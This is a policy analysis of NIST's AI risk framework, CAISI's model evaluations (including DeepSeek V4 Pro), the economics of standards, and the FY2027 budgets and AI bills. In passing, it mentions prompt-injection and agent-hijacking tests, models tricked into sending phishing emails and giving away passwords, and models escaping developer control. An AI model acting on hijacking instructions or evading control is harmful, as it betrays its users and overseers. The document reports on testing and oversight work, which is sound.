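The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the best-known part of NIST's AI work, is meant to help companies that use AI decide what to test and what to do about the results. It divides this work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

A bank that wants an AI assistant to handle customers' emails could apply the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the assistant and who may switch it off. Under "map", it records what the assistant can read and do, who could be hurt, and that strangers can send it text. Under "measure", it tests the assistant with hijacking attacks. Under "manage", it acts on the results, perhaps by having an employee approve every payment. The bank repeats the last three steps whenever the assistant or its surroundings change, and "govern" applies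 throughout.

The four functions break down into 72 more specific outcomes, such as understanding and documenting the legal requirements that apply to an AI system. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk. If the bank finds that one attack in ten succeeds, the framework helps it record the result and weigh the options, but the bank can still deploy the assistant.

Profiles adapt the framework to a technology or an industry. In July 2024, NIST published one for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It describes twelve risks, including false statements that a model presents confidently, help with chemical or biological weapons, and weak information security, which includes vulnerability to prompt injection. It suggests more than 200 actions to address these risks.

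Texas has given NIST's generative AI profile some legal force. A state law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own review and otherwise substantially complies with the profile. Companies in Texas therefore have a legal reason to follow the profile, largely regardless of whether its suggested actions work.

NIST has also drafted a profile that applies its older cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and stopping attackers who use AI. More than 6,500 people contributed ideas, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

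In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next version, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions.

### How CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory divide the work

The framework and its profiles belong to the Information Technology Laboratory, which would keep working on AI measurement if CAISI closed. CAISI can test some models before release under agreements that covered three leading developers by March 2026. They also let CAISI share the results confidentially and ignore terms of service that forbid attacks on the model.

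The laboratory mostly builds methods and programmes that any organization can use. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported the July launch of NIST's AI Technology Evaluation. Researchers contribute test data from their own fields, NIST runs leading models on the data, and developers can also submit models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that NIST keeps the data from developers so that a model can't score well by having seen the questions in training.

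| | CAISI | Information Technology Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The most capable American and foreign models | AI systems of many kinds |
| Tests | Hacking, chemistry and biology, agent hijacking, general ability | Hidden-data tests, generated text and images, effects on users |
| Guidance | How to run and report evaluations | Risk framework and profiles, vocabulary of attacks |
| Standards | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Zero drafts |

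The division is not strict, since the two wrote the statistical report together and both work on agents. In April webinar slides, NIST (2026) listed identity, authorization and measurement for agents among the laboratory's projects. CAISI also shares work with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test from the data company Scale AI, meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

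A legislator who wants better tests of unreleased models should therefore look at CAISI's budget, and one who wants guidance for hospitals or school districts should look at the laboratory's budget.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-documented evaluations are of Chinese models. In May, CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

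CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, which kept it from picking the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the nine use questions that are not public: PortBench, which CAISI built itself, and a set of abstract puzzles that belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. To check that it was running the model properly, CAISI first reproduced one of the scores DeepSeek had reported.

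These are some of the results for DeepSeek and for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
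| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and that the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, with each of the five fields counting equally. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek scored 51 points higher than the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini, but that lead is uncertain because GPT-5.4 mini's score had a margin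 of error of 46 points, on top of DeepSeek's 28.

The eight-month figure comes from comparing DeepSeek's score with the trend for American models, and it depends on the mix of subjects. DeepSeek was at most three points behind GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics benchmarks, and most of the gap comes from the benchmarks in the first three rows of the table. DeepSeek might do worse on those benchmarks than on the others because it had seen many of the public questions in training, or because it is weaker at hacking and abstract puzzles. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and outsiders can't repeat the two tests whose questions are not public.

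The evaluation was still useful to buyers. It found that DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It did not test for prompt injection, as CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models had. The earlier evaluation found that attackers could trick those models more easily than leading American ones into sending phishing emails, running malicious software and giving away passwords.

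### Whether standards research pays

The strongest economic evidence for NIST's approach comes from encryption. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers around the world to propose a replacement for the government's ageing cipher. It received 15 acceptable designs and let anyone, including the competitors, spend years trying to break them. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgian researchers, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard and now protects much of the world's internet traffic, stored files and payments.

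In *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017* (2018), a study for NIST, David Leech, Stacey Ferris and John Scott estimated the standard's value. They surveyed organizations that made or used encryption products and asked about the costs they would have faced without the standard, such as developing and checking their own ciphers and making incompatible products work together. They compared these avoided costs with the programme's cost. For the organizations that answered, benefits were 29 times the costs. When they extended the answers to the rest of the economy, the benefits came to at least $250 billion, almost 2,000 times the costs.

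The difference between 29 and almost 2,000 is a reason for caution, because the larger number depends on assuming that organizations outside the survey benefited in a similar way. The respondents also had to imagine twenty years without the standard. Industry might have settled on another good cipher, in which case NIST would deserve credit only for the benefits beyond what that cipher would have provided.

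Alan O'Connor and Ross Loomis (2010) dealt with this problem more directly in an earlier study for NIST. They examined role-based access control, which gives employees permissions according to their jobs and which NIST had helped to develop and standardize. Because companies would have adopted the method later without NIST, O'Connor and Loomis credited the agency with only $1.1 billion of the estimated $6.1 billion total benefit, which is still a large amount for a small research programme.

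Both studies are about successes. An average return on standards research would also have to include projects that nobody used. Some of NIST's failures have also done harm. In 2006 it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers from the National Security Agency. Cryptographers soon warned that it could contain a back door. NIST told people to stop using it in 2013, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion.

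The encryption result may not carry over to AI, for several reasons. A cipher has an exact definition, so a laboratory can feed a product known inputs and check that every output is right. No such check exists for resistance to prompt injection. The cipher has also lasted for a quarter of a century, while an AI model may last months. Finally, two computers need the same cipher to talk to each other, which makes a common standard valuable even if a slightly better cipher exists, whereas hospitals need a common AI test only if someone wants to compare their results.

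Some AI standards are more like encryption standards. Protocols that let agents prove their identity work only if both sides use the same system, and a laboratory can test whether a product complies. The encryption study is therefore better evidence for this part of the agent initiative than for benchmarks or the risk framework.

### Adoption without change

A company can say that it follows NIST's AI risk framework without testing anything new, and the paperwork has become easy. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026), a consultant, used AI to match a separate set of company controls to all 72 of the framework's outcomes, and reviewed the match the next day. According to this match, the controls met 47 of the outcomes directly and the other 25 in part. Such a list helps a manager decide where to start, but it doesn't show whether the company's AI assistant would obey strangers.

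Direct evidence on whether the framework changes practice is lacking, but other industries have tried voluntary codes. The American chemical industry adopted one, an environmental programme called Responsible Care, in 1988 after the Bhopal disaster. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme then had no outside inspections and hardly any penalties. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) found better results for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires an outside audit for certification. Certified plants cut their emissions more than similar uncertified plants.

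NIST's framework resembles Responsible Care in this respect, since nobody inspects the companies that adopt it and NIST issues no certificate. If the comparison holds, the framework will do more good where a buyer, insurer or regulator asks for test results than where a company only announces that it has adopted the framework.

NIST is developing tests of what happens when people use a system. In August, NIST (2026) announced the TEVV-Athlon, a method for designing an assessment around a particular use and its real-world outcomes. An older project, ARIA, combines several kinds of evidence about how a system affects its users. In its report on ARIA's pilot, NIST acknowledged that it was still working out how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final score. A hospital cannot yet order either one as a test and compare its results with another hospital's.

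In comments on NIST's draft AI 800-2, Princeton University researchers drew on more than 500 test runs with 14 leading models to argue that accuracy is not enough. Two assistants may both complete 90% of their tasks, but an owner can keep an assistant away from the tasks it fails only if they are always the same 10%. The researchers wanted NIST to make reliability a main goal of evaluation, though they called their findings preliminary. NIST had already acknowledged when it announced the draft that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and had asked readers when other methods would be better.

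### Who writes the standard, and how fast

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients that those who join the agent initiative early may help shape standards before they affect government purchasing and supervision. This is sensible advice, but early involvement could also leave a large company with a standard that suits its own products. Some leading developers sponsored the prompt injection competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper. Developers know the models best, but they also have an interest in which measure of success people use.

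Taking part in a standards body can require years of meetings, which a small firm or university department may not be able to afford. NIST hopes zero drafts will help, because anyone can comment on them by email before the formal standards process starts. *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), from ANSI, the body that coordinates private standards in the United States, adds that ready-made templates could help organizations that lack the resources to design their own.

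Commenting takes staff time. Four NIST deadlines on AI evaluation and agents fell between 9 March and 2 April 2026. They were for the request on agent security, the listening sessions, the benchmark guide and the paper on agent identity. A company with a standards department could meet all four, but a charity that represents patients probably had to choose among them.

Writing a standard too early could entrench a bad method. Suppose a standards body had adopted the attacks that CAISI started with in 2024 and required agents to resist 85% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed, although a new attack succeeded against it four times out of five. Companies would have had a certificate to show their customers and less reason to look for new attacks.

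Waiting also has drawbacks, because standards take a long time to develop even when the process goes smoothly. NIST announced the zero drafts in March 2025 and published the first full one 16 months later. The International Organization for Standardization says its standards usually take about three years, during which a developer could release several generations of models.

NIST partly addresses this by choosing topics with settled research and leaving out specific methods. The zero draft on testing, for instance, will cover how an organization can choose and justify a test without naming one. NIST also reissues its vocabulary of attacks, with editions in 2025 and 2026, and the organizers of the prompt injection competition plan to update their test every quarter.

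For prompt injection, a standard could specify how to run the test and keep the attacks in a separate list that is updated often. It could require a laboratory to write new attacks for each model, report the number of attempts and what the attacker knew, and give separate results for serious harms. These rules would still apply as models change. The standard would need permanent funding, however, because skilled people would have to write new attacks every few months.

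## The budgets and bills of 2026

Permanent funding for such a standard would have to come from NIST's laboratory budget, which Congress trimmed in FY2026 and may cut much further in FY2027. For FY2027, the president wants to increase NIST's spending on AI while shrinking the agency overall, and to cut NSF by more than half. Legislators have also proposed several bills that would give both agencies new AI work.

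### Federal funding from FY2024 to FY2027

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The laboratory row excludes projects that members of Congress request for their own states and districts. A dash means the source budget tables and summaries do not list the amount separately.

| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 | — |
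| NIST's AI work | — | — | at least 55 | 73 | — | — |
| CAISI | up to 10 | — | up to 10 | 27 or 28 | — | — |
| NSF | 9,060 | 9,060 | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 | about 8,830 |

The FY2024 amounts come from that year's appropriations act and its explanatory statement. CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute at the time. NIST's laboratory figures for later years come from its June budget presentation (NIST, 2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing with Kratsios, covers both agencies.

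For FY2026, Congress's explanatory statement directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST for AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because it sets no minimum for CAISI, NIST could comply while spending the whole $55 million in its Information Technology Laboratory. NIST's own budget papers list slightly higher FY2026 amounts of $56 million for AI and $11 million for CAISI.

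The FY2026 act left NIST's laboratories with about $13 million less than the year before. The account that pays for them grew by $392 million, to $1,249.2 million, but $405.3 million of the new total was for local projects.

Local projects also distort the comparison between the FY2027 request and FY2026 funding, this time by making the cut look larger. The administration asked for $853.9 million for all of NIST, 54% less than in FY2026. About two-thirds of the reduction comes from leaving out one-time local projects, and another $175 million comes from closing a programme that advises small manufacturers. Funding for NIST's laboratories would fall by $114.7 million, or 14%.

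Within that smaller laboratory budget, AI would gain $17 million. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million, and funding for all the laboratories' non-AI work would fall by about a sixth. NIST's AI researchers borrow methods from the rest of the agency, including its statisticians, so these cuts may offset some of the benefit of the extra $17 million.

### Why CAISI's request is $27 million or $28 million

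The House Science Committee's briefing paper puts the requested CAISI budget at $27 million, while NIST's presentation puts it at $28 million. The difference probably comes from whether the total includes $0.947 million for "adjustments" to the existing AI budget. That amount and $16.053 million to expand CAISI make up the $17 million increase for AI. Adding only the expansion money to CAISI's current $11 million gives $27.05 million, and adding both gives $28 million.

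If this is right, $27 million is the better number, because the adjustments apply to NIST's AI work in general. Either way, CAISI's budget would be about two and a half times its current size.

The briefing paper divides the expansion into two parts. About $11 million is for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their weaknesses and any threat to national security, and $5 million is for researching frontier models and publishing the results. The paper describes the second part as "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The $11 million is plainly for risk research. How much of the $5 million counts as risk research depends on whether CAISI measures political slant or tries to change it.

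The increase would also support 34 new positions in NIST's AI programmes. If evaluating each model cost $4.4 million, as assumed in the earlier example, $16 million would pay for three to four more full evaluations a year. NIST justifies the money mainly by the spread of American AI and by "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It lists testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats after these goals.

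### What the House and Senate would do

The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. The account that funds them would receive $1 billion, but the other $274.6 million is for local projects. The bill would also keep the programme for small manufacturers. If CAISI received its full increase under the House bill, the other laboratories would lose a little more than under the president's plan.

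The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority. The House total is higher, at $1.3 billion, but it includes the local projects. The Senate summary does not divide NIST's money between laboratories, projects and buildings, so the totals are a poor guide to which chamber would treat AI measurement better.

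In its opening pages, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among several fields, including quantum science and weather research, in which the committee wants to "enhance American competitiveness". The committee applies this goal to NSF, NIST and the agency that forecasts the weather. The passage does not specify an amount for AI or distinguish research on making AI more capable from research on its risks.

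CAISI's increase therefore depends heavily on the joint statement that negotiators write for the finished bill. Even if the statement lists $27 million, repeating the words "up to" before that figure would still let the Commerce Department spend less.

### NSF and the larger sums

Changes to NSF's budget could affect AI risk research more than anything Congress does for CAISI, because NSF is much bigger. One per cent of its FY2026 budget is $87.5 million, more than the president requested for all of NIST's AI work.

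The request includes $655.2 million for AI at NSF, about a sixth of the agency's budget after the proposed cuts. This is less than NSF planned to spend on AI in FY2025, even though the administration calls AI a priority. The figure covers all kinds of AI research. If a tenth went to research on risks, which is only a guess, that would be about $66 million, more than twice the requested CAISI budget.

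NSF expects that under the president's budget request it could fund 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%. Some AI researchers would be less affected because their field is a priority, but a young economist who wants to study liability for AI accidents probably would not be so protected. The president also proposed closing the directorate that funds social, behavioural and economic science, where many governance researchers would apply for grants.

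*Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, found that the House committee encouraged NSF "to support research on AI's implications on society". But the committee neither accepted nor rejected the closure of NSF's social science directorate. The encouragement comes without money and does not oblige NSF to fund any grants, and the closure would remove many of the staff who know how to judge such proposals.

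The House bill would cut combined funding for NSF's main research account and science education by 20.6%, from $8,114.8 million in FY2026 to $6,440.1 million. COSSA's table shows a cut of 10.3% because its FY2026 figure for the research account excludes science education, which had a separate budget of $938.3 million. The House would move science education into the research account without adding that budget.

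The Senate bill would keep NSF funding close to its present level. In *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Irene Ngun, policy director of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, reports that the Senate committee explicitly rejected closing the agency's social science directorate. The committee also wants NSF to announce its funding opportunities on time. Ngun links such requirements to growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend money.

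### Where the budget stood on 6 December

As of 6 December, more than two months into FY2027, NIST and NSF were operating under a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. Ngun wrote on 19 November that House and Senate negotiators had not settled the amounts or the protective language.

The House bill had advanced furthest. The House Appropriations Committee approved it 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Two days later, the committee reported the bill, H.R. 8845, to the full House.

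The Senate Appropriations Committee released the text of *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) only on 12 November. The first page describes it as a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The page is still dated June, when the committee had reportedly hoped to begin.

The FY2026 negotiations are the best guide to what may happen next. The president proposed deep cuts to science that year too, but Congress cut NSF's funding by only about 3%, in a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. A similar outcome would leave NSF much nearer the Senate's $8.83 billion than the House's $7 billion. The FY2026 negotiations are a weaker guide to CAISI's funding, because this time the administration wants the increase.

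Congress has other requests to consider in the same weeks. On 12 November the administration asked for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control, and by 17 November it had raised the request to $50.1 billion. It also wants a large increase for defence. These requests come from different bills, but the negotiators have limited money and time for all of them.

If Congress passes another stopgap, NIST can keep funding CAISI at roughly its FY2026 rate, but most of the 34 new positions will probably have to wait. A stopgap for the rest of the fiscal year, as in FY2025, would eliminate the increase unless Congress wrote in an exception. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill that has not become law by then will have to reintroduce it.

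### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Obernolte, would write CAISI into law, whereas one year's funding would leave the centre's purpose and future unsettled. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032 for a Center for AI Security and Innovation (still abbreviated CAISI) inside NIST. Members debated whether that was enough and left the amount open for later negotiation.

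The bill would authorize $20 million for CAISI, twice what Congress allowed for FY2026 but less than the $27 million the administration requested for FY2027. Although the bill is meant to strengthen CAISI, passing it unchanged could make the full request slightly harder to obtain, because the House rule against unauthorized appropriations also covers amounts above an authorized ceiling.

The bill authorizes money for six fiscal years, but the section that creates the centre would expire five years after the bill became law. If the president signed it in January 2027, the centre's legal basis would end in January 2032, with more than eight months of FY2032 left. Congress could extend the section, as it often does with expiring provisions.

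Most of the centre's duties would be risk research or close to it. The director would have to:

- evaluate American AI systems, and those of foreign adversaries, for weaknesses and security risks
- reach voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems, in secret where necessary, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
- improve defences against attacks such as prompt injection and the theft of models
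- run a programme of measurement research on what AI systems can and cannot do, and how this changes
- find out whether companies adopt voluntary standards, and what stops them

The last duty could supply some of the missing evidence on NIST's risk framework, but it covers only adoption and barriers, not whether adoption reduces harm.

Many of the bill's duties apply only to "covered" AI systems. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST, through the centre, would have to define these by the features and abilities that affect national or economic security. A model that can find flaws in banking software would surely qualify, but a companion chatbot that encourages teenagers to harm themselves might not. The director could still choose to evaluate other relevant systems.

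The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. That is far less than a leading AI company pays a senior researcher, but it might be enough for someone who already wants to work in government.

Developers that cooperated would receive strong protection. The centre could not publish the information they provided without their consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the related activity. The centre could not make or enforce rules, and it could choose whether to publish its evaluations. The bill might therefore produce much knowledge that never becomes freely available to everyone.

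### New work for NIST without new money

The House Science Committee approved nine other bills at the same meeting. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists all ten. Based on Roll Call's descriptions, six would assign work to NIST and four to NSF.

Several of the NIST bills concern risk. One would have the agency set up a voluntary programme to track flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Another would support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content, which would help people identify fakes. A third would start a pilot programme on documenting AI models, a subject NIST already covers in its zero drafts. Among the NSF bills, the Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) would support training for people who build trustworthy AI systems.

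Each of these new duties is fairly cheap, but NIST would have to pay for them all. If Congress added them but kept the agency's AI budget at $55 million, the flaw-tracking programme would compete for staff with the benchmark guide and the agent standards. Legislators can vote for all ten bills without deciding which of NIST's existing projects should stop.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

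The Great American AI Act is much broader and is still a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives. Obernolte and Trahan released it on 4 June to collect comments from companies, researchers and the public before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

Its $100 million a year for CAISI would be five times the amount in the committee's bill, but for three years instead of six. FY2027 has already begun, so a law passed in 2027 might support only two full years at the higher level.

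Some of the centre's duties in the draft would fund the kind of measurement research that current benchmarks need. CAISI would catalogue the metrics and test methods that companies and universities use for AI systems, and check whether they work. It would also develop ways to detect and label synthetic images, sound and text, and produce material to help other agencies run evaluations.

Other parts of the draft would create a new demand for research. Independent organizations, licensed under the act, would audit the developers of frontier models to judge whether they had done enough about catastrophic risk. The draft defines frontier models as broadly trained, general-purpose models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage,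 from certain causes, including a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction or escapes its developer's control.

To pass the audit, a developer must take precautions adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Auditors have no accepted way to judge this. They would need to estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen and how far the safeguards lower that chance, and they would need a way to compare the remaining risk with benefits such as faster software development. CAISI would analyse the audit reports, so its researchers could at least see where auditors disagreed and work on better methods.

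The draft also covers research outside CAISI, with sections on testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems), awards for research into AI in education, and a research hub for AI's effects on workers. Another section calls for a report on the security of data centres, open-source software and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Some of this work is risk research, some helps deployment, and some does both. A hospital could use a testbed to find out that a diagnostic system fails on older patients, or to get a working system into use sooner.

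In July the sponsors introduced the larger draft's part on frontier models as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The sponsors' summary lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports, continuing assessments and model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The requirements would increase with the developer's size.

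These are all duties for companies, not grants or research programmes. The FRONTIER Act could still add to the research, because developers would have to pay auditors, and incident reports would give researchers data that companies now keep private. But without a companion bill for CAISI, there would be no obvious source of money for checking whether the audits are any good.

### Computing for university researchers

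The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385), also sponsored by Obernolte, would make the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource a permanent part of federal law. The Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. As introduced, the bill would have NSF oversee the resource and an outside organization run it day to day, and would give researchers, teachers and students access to computing power, data and training materials.

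The National AI Research Resource has existed as a pilot since January 2024, and Congress provided only $30 million for it in FY2026. In January 2023, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years, or more than $430 million a year. AI experiments have become much more expensive since then.

Obernolte, arguing for the bill, told the committee that as the computing needed for advanced AI grows, the research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies". This is close to the argument that public money should support people who cannot get the work funded elsewhere.

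Most of the computing time would go to research on other subjects, since the resource is also open to astronomers and biologists. But people who study AI risk need it more than most. A doctoral student who wants to plant a hidden goal in a large open-weight model and test whether an interpretability method finds it may need more chips than a university department can afford. For work like this, the pilot may be as valuable as a cash grant.

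### NSF grants and prizes

NSF can already fund risk research without a new law. In 2023, it joined Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in offering $20 million for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. That year, NSF and NIST also gave $20 million over five years to an institute led by the University of Maryland that studies trustworthy AI and the public's role in designing it. Unlike a one-year contract, a five-year grant lasts long enough to train a group of doctoral students.

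These programmes depend on NSF's general research money, so the dispute over the agency's total budget affects them more than any AI bill does. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in FY2027, and the president requested about a fifth of that.

The Great American AI Act draft also has a section on federal grand challenges, in which the government offers a prize for solving a defined problem. For scale, a 2024 Senate bill, the AI Grand Challenges Act, would have had NSF offer prizes of at least $1 million each, and at least $10 million for a breakthrough in using AI against cancer.

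A prize costs the government little if nobody succeeds, and the government doesn't have to choose a team in advance. But somebody must be able to recognize the winner. Prizes therefore suit a problem such as finding deliberately planted flaws in a model, because the organizers know where the flaws are. They suit alignment in general much less well, since nobody can yet check whether a team has solved it. Prizes also favour teams that can pay for the work upfront, so a university group might need the shared computing resource before it could compete.

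### What the AI Action Plan recommends

The administration listed its research priorities in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Much of the plan is about removing regulation and building data centres, but it includes more research on AI risks than its reputation suggests.

The most ambitious item is a technology programme on interpretability, robustness and control (keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set). DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would lead it, with CAISI and NSF as partners. The plan also recommends that several departments organize a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

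Under the plan, NIST, the Department of Energy and NSF would develop the science of measuring AI models, and Energy and NSF would also invest in testbeds. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The draft Great American AI Act would make some of this law, including the twice-yearly meetings.

The action plan could not provide money, and it set neither a budget nor a deadline for most of these items. The administration's clearest request for NIST funding to carry them out is the proposed increase for CAISI. DARPA's funds come from the defence appropriations bill, so none of the amounts for NIST and NSF would pay for its part of the interpretability programme. NSF's part would have to come from a budget that the administration wants to cut by 55%.

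### Five billion dollars for AI in science

The administration has offered far more for using AI than for studying its risks. On 22 July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The same day, Kratsios said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

The pledge's stated purpose is AI for science, not risk research. A small part of it might still produce knowledge about risk, for instance if a laboratory had to find out how often an AI system invents experimental results.

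To spend the $5 billion, the administration needs either a new appropriation or authority to use funds that Congress has already provided. In July 2025, Congress provided smaller sums for the same purpose, giving the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems and the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million to speed up its work with AI. The $150 million is 15 times the most that CAISI could receive in FY2026.

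The $5 billion is larger than the president's entire FY2027 request for NSF. Spread over ten years, it would still come to $500 million a year, about 18 times the budget the administration wants for CAISI.

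## Whether risk research slows deployment or supports it

The administration wants $5 billion for using AI in science and $27 million for CAISI, and some legislators see a choice between the two. People who think risk research slows deployment may mean that it diverts money and talent from products, or that its findings lead to restrictive rules. Those who think it supports deployment mean that its findings make AI more reliable, so more people will use it. Risk research can have all of these effects at once.

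### Competition for money and people

Safety research competes with deployment most directly inside AI companies, where a chip running a safety experiment can't serve customers or train a new model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives half of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If the developer doubled the safety share by taking chips from capability research, that research would slow by about 5%, and an 18-month development period would end about 18 days late. The delay is small because the safety share starts so low, though the shares are assumptions.

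Experienced people are scarcer than chips, but few of the people a safety programme most wants work on product teams. If NIST filled all 34 AI positions in the president's request from the safety teams in Olson's count, those teams would lose about 9% of their staff, and the companies' other 10,000 or so employees would continue their work as before.

In Congress, CAISI competes for money more with prisons and the census than with AI deployment. Risk research would seriously compete with deployment at the scale Jones has in mind, because a programme costing 1% of GDP could not find enough staff without hiring engineers who now build products.

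### Findings that lead to restrictions

Evidence of danger has already led to a product's withdrawal. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the White House then ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test such abilities before release. It also reports that on 12 June, prompted by a vulnerability, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from public use.

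Bullock criticizes the government for being caught by surprise and using powers not designed for AI, but does not judge whether the decision was right. More research beforehand might have allowed a narrower response, such as fixing the vulnerability while the model stayed available. It might also have led officials to act sooner.

Even the prospect of stricter law can discourage companies. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. It also cites evidence that companies sometimes respond to news of harm by developing safer technology.

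The bills in Congress would strengthen the connection between findings and restrictions in some ways and weaken it in others. Under the FRONTIER Act, evidence of an "imminent catastrophic risk" could justify emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Great American AI Act draft, like H.R. 9363, would ban using information from developers to regulate them. It would also have CAISI report problems that might justify "legislative or regulatory action, including deregulation".

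### Reliability, trust and adoption

Supporters of NIST's work argue that buyers will use AI more if they can trust it. This is plausible for a hospital or a bank, which may have to explain a failure to a court. But many people evidently use AI without trusting it. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that about 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

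American companies also had other reasons for not using AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, used a Census Bureau survey from late 2023 and early 2024. Companies that did not plan to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business. AI can do far more now, so fewer companies would probably give that answer today, and doubts about reliability may matter more among companies that still don't plan to use it.

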